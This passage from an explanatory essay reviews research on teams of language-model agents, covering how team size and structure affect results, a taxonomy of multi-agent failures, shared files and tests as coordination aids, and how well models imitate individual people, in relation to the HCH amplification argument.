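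Across all the teams and tasks, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, because large gains and large losses cancelled out.

All the designs had about the same total budget for reasoning, so each agent in a larger team had less. This is a fair way to compare designs for everyday use but a hard test for amplification, which is meant to use much more reasoning than one agent would. The experiment shows that dividing a fixed amount of reasoning often wastes it. It provides less evidence about whether a team with ten times the budget could do something that a single agent can't.

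Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. On the last two types of task they added, this rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. The exact threshold is uncertain because the statistical evidence for it weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six types of task. Teams also did not always help when a single agent scored low, as the command-line tasks show. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones solve far more of these tasks alone. If the rule holds, teams of newer models should be most useful on harder problems than these.

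Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. These factors estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. When the researchers compared failure rates directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The amplification factors also didn't significantly predict success after the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

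A lead agent did help with some kinds of error. In 24% of cases, agents working separately ignored facts they had already established, and a lead agent reduced this to 8%. Coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were most common in the combined design, where they occurred in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for teams with only a lead agent.

Mixing different models in a team helped less than the experience of human crews might suggest. In a small test on web research, teams with a lead agent scored almost 13 percentage points lower when they mixed strong and weak models than when every member was strong. Teams whose members had equal roles gained two points from mixing. But the test provides little evidence about the value of different perspectives, because weaker models differ mainly in ability, whereas a ship's plotter contributes a different view of the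 same number.

Later work also suggests that teams have a best size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the total number of tokens and the number per agent rose. These figures measure only token use, however, and a larger team might still build a better application.

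### How agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at failures in seven popular systems for running agent teams, using more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators. They read 150 records of what the agents did and identified 14 kinds of failure. The annotators' agreement was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then helped label a collection of more than 1,600 records.

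The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. The first comes from the system's design, such as unclear roles or instructions. The second arises between agents, when they misunderstand or ignore each other. The third is failure to check the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that these groups match three places where designers can add checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the test for whether the whole task is finished.

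*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from forecasting. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates until the minority abandoned a correct view, much as in the experiments on discussion among copies of a model. In the other, each agent passed its work to the next, and the later agents never checked whether the early evidence had any substance. The team ended up with a confident estimate based on very little evidence. The paper classes this second case as a failure of checking. The wrong weight in Melbourne spread in much the same way.

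Failures like these can be hard to see. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, runs that go wrong often finish without any error message. When several language models judged the same failed runs, they sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. This disagreement is a reason to trust the 150 records read by people over the labels on the larger collection. Like accident reports, these records can't show how often each kind of mistake occurs and gets corrected.

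*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, but may do so more often because language models think differently from people. Experience with human crews therefore helps identify which failures to look for in agent teams, but it is a poor guide to how often they will happen.

### Files, logs and tests

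People who build agent systems now use many of the arrangements Hutchins described, whether or not they have read him. An agent can write its findings to a file that other agents read, as the recorder on the Palau wrote bearings in a log. The file outlasts any one context window, so an agent that starts fresh can see what the others have done. It can also return to the original text instead of relying on a summary that may omit something important.

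Zhang and colleagues measured how much difference a file can make. They gave long inputs to two coding agents, sometimes directly and sometimes in a file that the agent could search:

| Agent | Questions about a large program | Questions across 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, text given directly | 18 | 0 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64 | 94 |
| Claude Code, text given directly | 12 | 0 |
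| Claude Code, text in a file | 62 | 84 |

Each agent used the same model in both conditions. Like the navigator's nomogram, the file changed which skill the task required, because the agent could search the text instead of processing millions of words at once. The gain was much smaller when the task was to compare pairs of items, where OpenCode went from 3 to 5, because searching helps little when every item matters.

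Fixed formats work partly like standard phrases in a cockpit. In the Hanoi experiment, each call had to state its move and the new position in a prescribed form, so a program could reject an answer with a missing disk before it reached the next call. Tests are more like the third line of position. If one agent writes a program and another runs it on examples with known results, a mistake can show up even if both agents believe the program is correct. The players in Ought's relay also found tests valuable, and a good test might have exposed the wrong line that 41 people missed.

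These tools also have the weaknesses of their counterparts on ships and aircraft. An agent that finds a wrong figure in a shared file may have no sign that anyone doubted it. If the same agent writes both the program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both, a common-source error. Checks on each part can also miss problems in how the parts work together, as the engineers of the Mars Polar Lander found. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that someone who can act on the result must therefore check the whole system.

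### How closely models imitate people

HCH assumes perfect copies of a person. Developers begin training today's language models in a related way, by having them predict text written mostly by people. This teaches a model to continue many people's writing rather than to answer as one particular person would. Developers then train the model further with rewards, for example for answers that people prefer or for solutions that pass an automatic check. A reward for a correct solution doesn't depend on whether any person would have reached it the same way.

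Zhang and colleagues trained two small models to split problems recursively without human demonstrations. One learned to make better recursive calls from 1,000 examples produced by a larger model. The other learned only from rewards for correct answers and could then handle much longer inputs than those in its training.

Imitating a particular person's judgment has been difficult from the start. Ought struggled to make useful predictions in a separate 2018 project on the answers people give after thinking about a question for some time. Models have improved greatly since then. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and gave the transcripts to a language model, which predicted each person's answers to a long-running US social survey. The model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves were when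 they retook the survey two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, the model would match about 68%.

A model can score well and still capture little about the individual. In 19 studies, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with those of models given detailed information about each person. The models matched people's answers with about 75% accuracy, but models given only basic facts such as age and sex did just as well. Many people give similar answers to many questions, so a model can often be right by predicting the typical answer. The correlation between people's answers and those of their models, which depends on capturing how people differ, was only about 0.2.

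Both studies tested answers to fairly short questions. A copy in HCH would have to do much more, such as decide how to split an unfamiliar problem, notice that a sub-answer looks wrong and ask about it again. A model could predict a person's opinions well and still do these things differently from that person. The misread list in the Hanoi puzzle is a small example, since a person looking at the actual pegs would be unlikely to mistake the bottom disk for the top one.

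For many uses the difference doesn't matter, because a team of agents that solves a problem is useful even if it barely resembles a group of people. It does matter for the argument that HCH would be safe, which relied on every copy having the judgment and aims of a trusted person. An agent team's good results show that divided work can succeed, but not that its members share anyone's aims.
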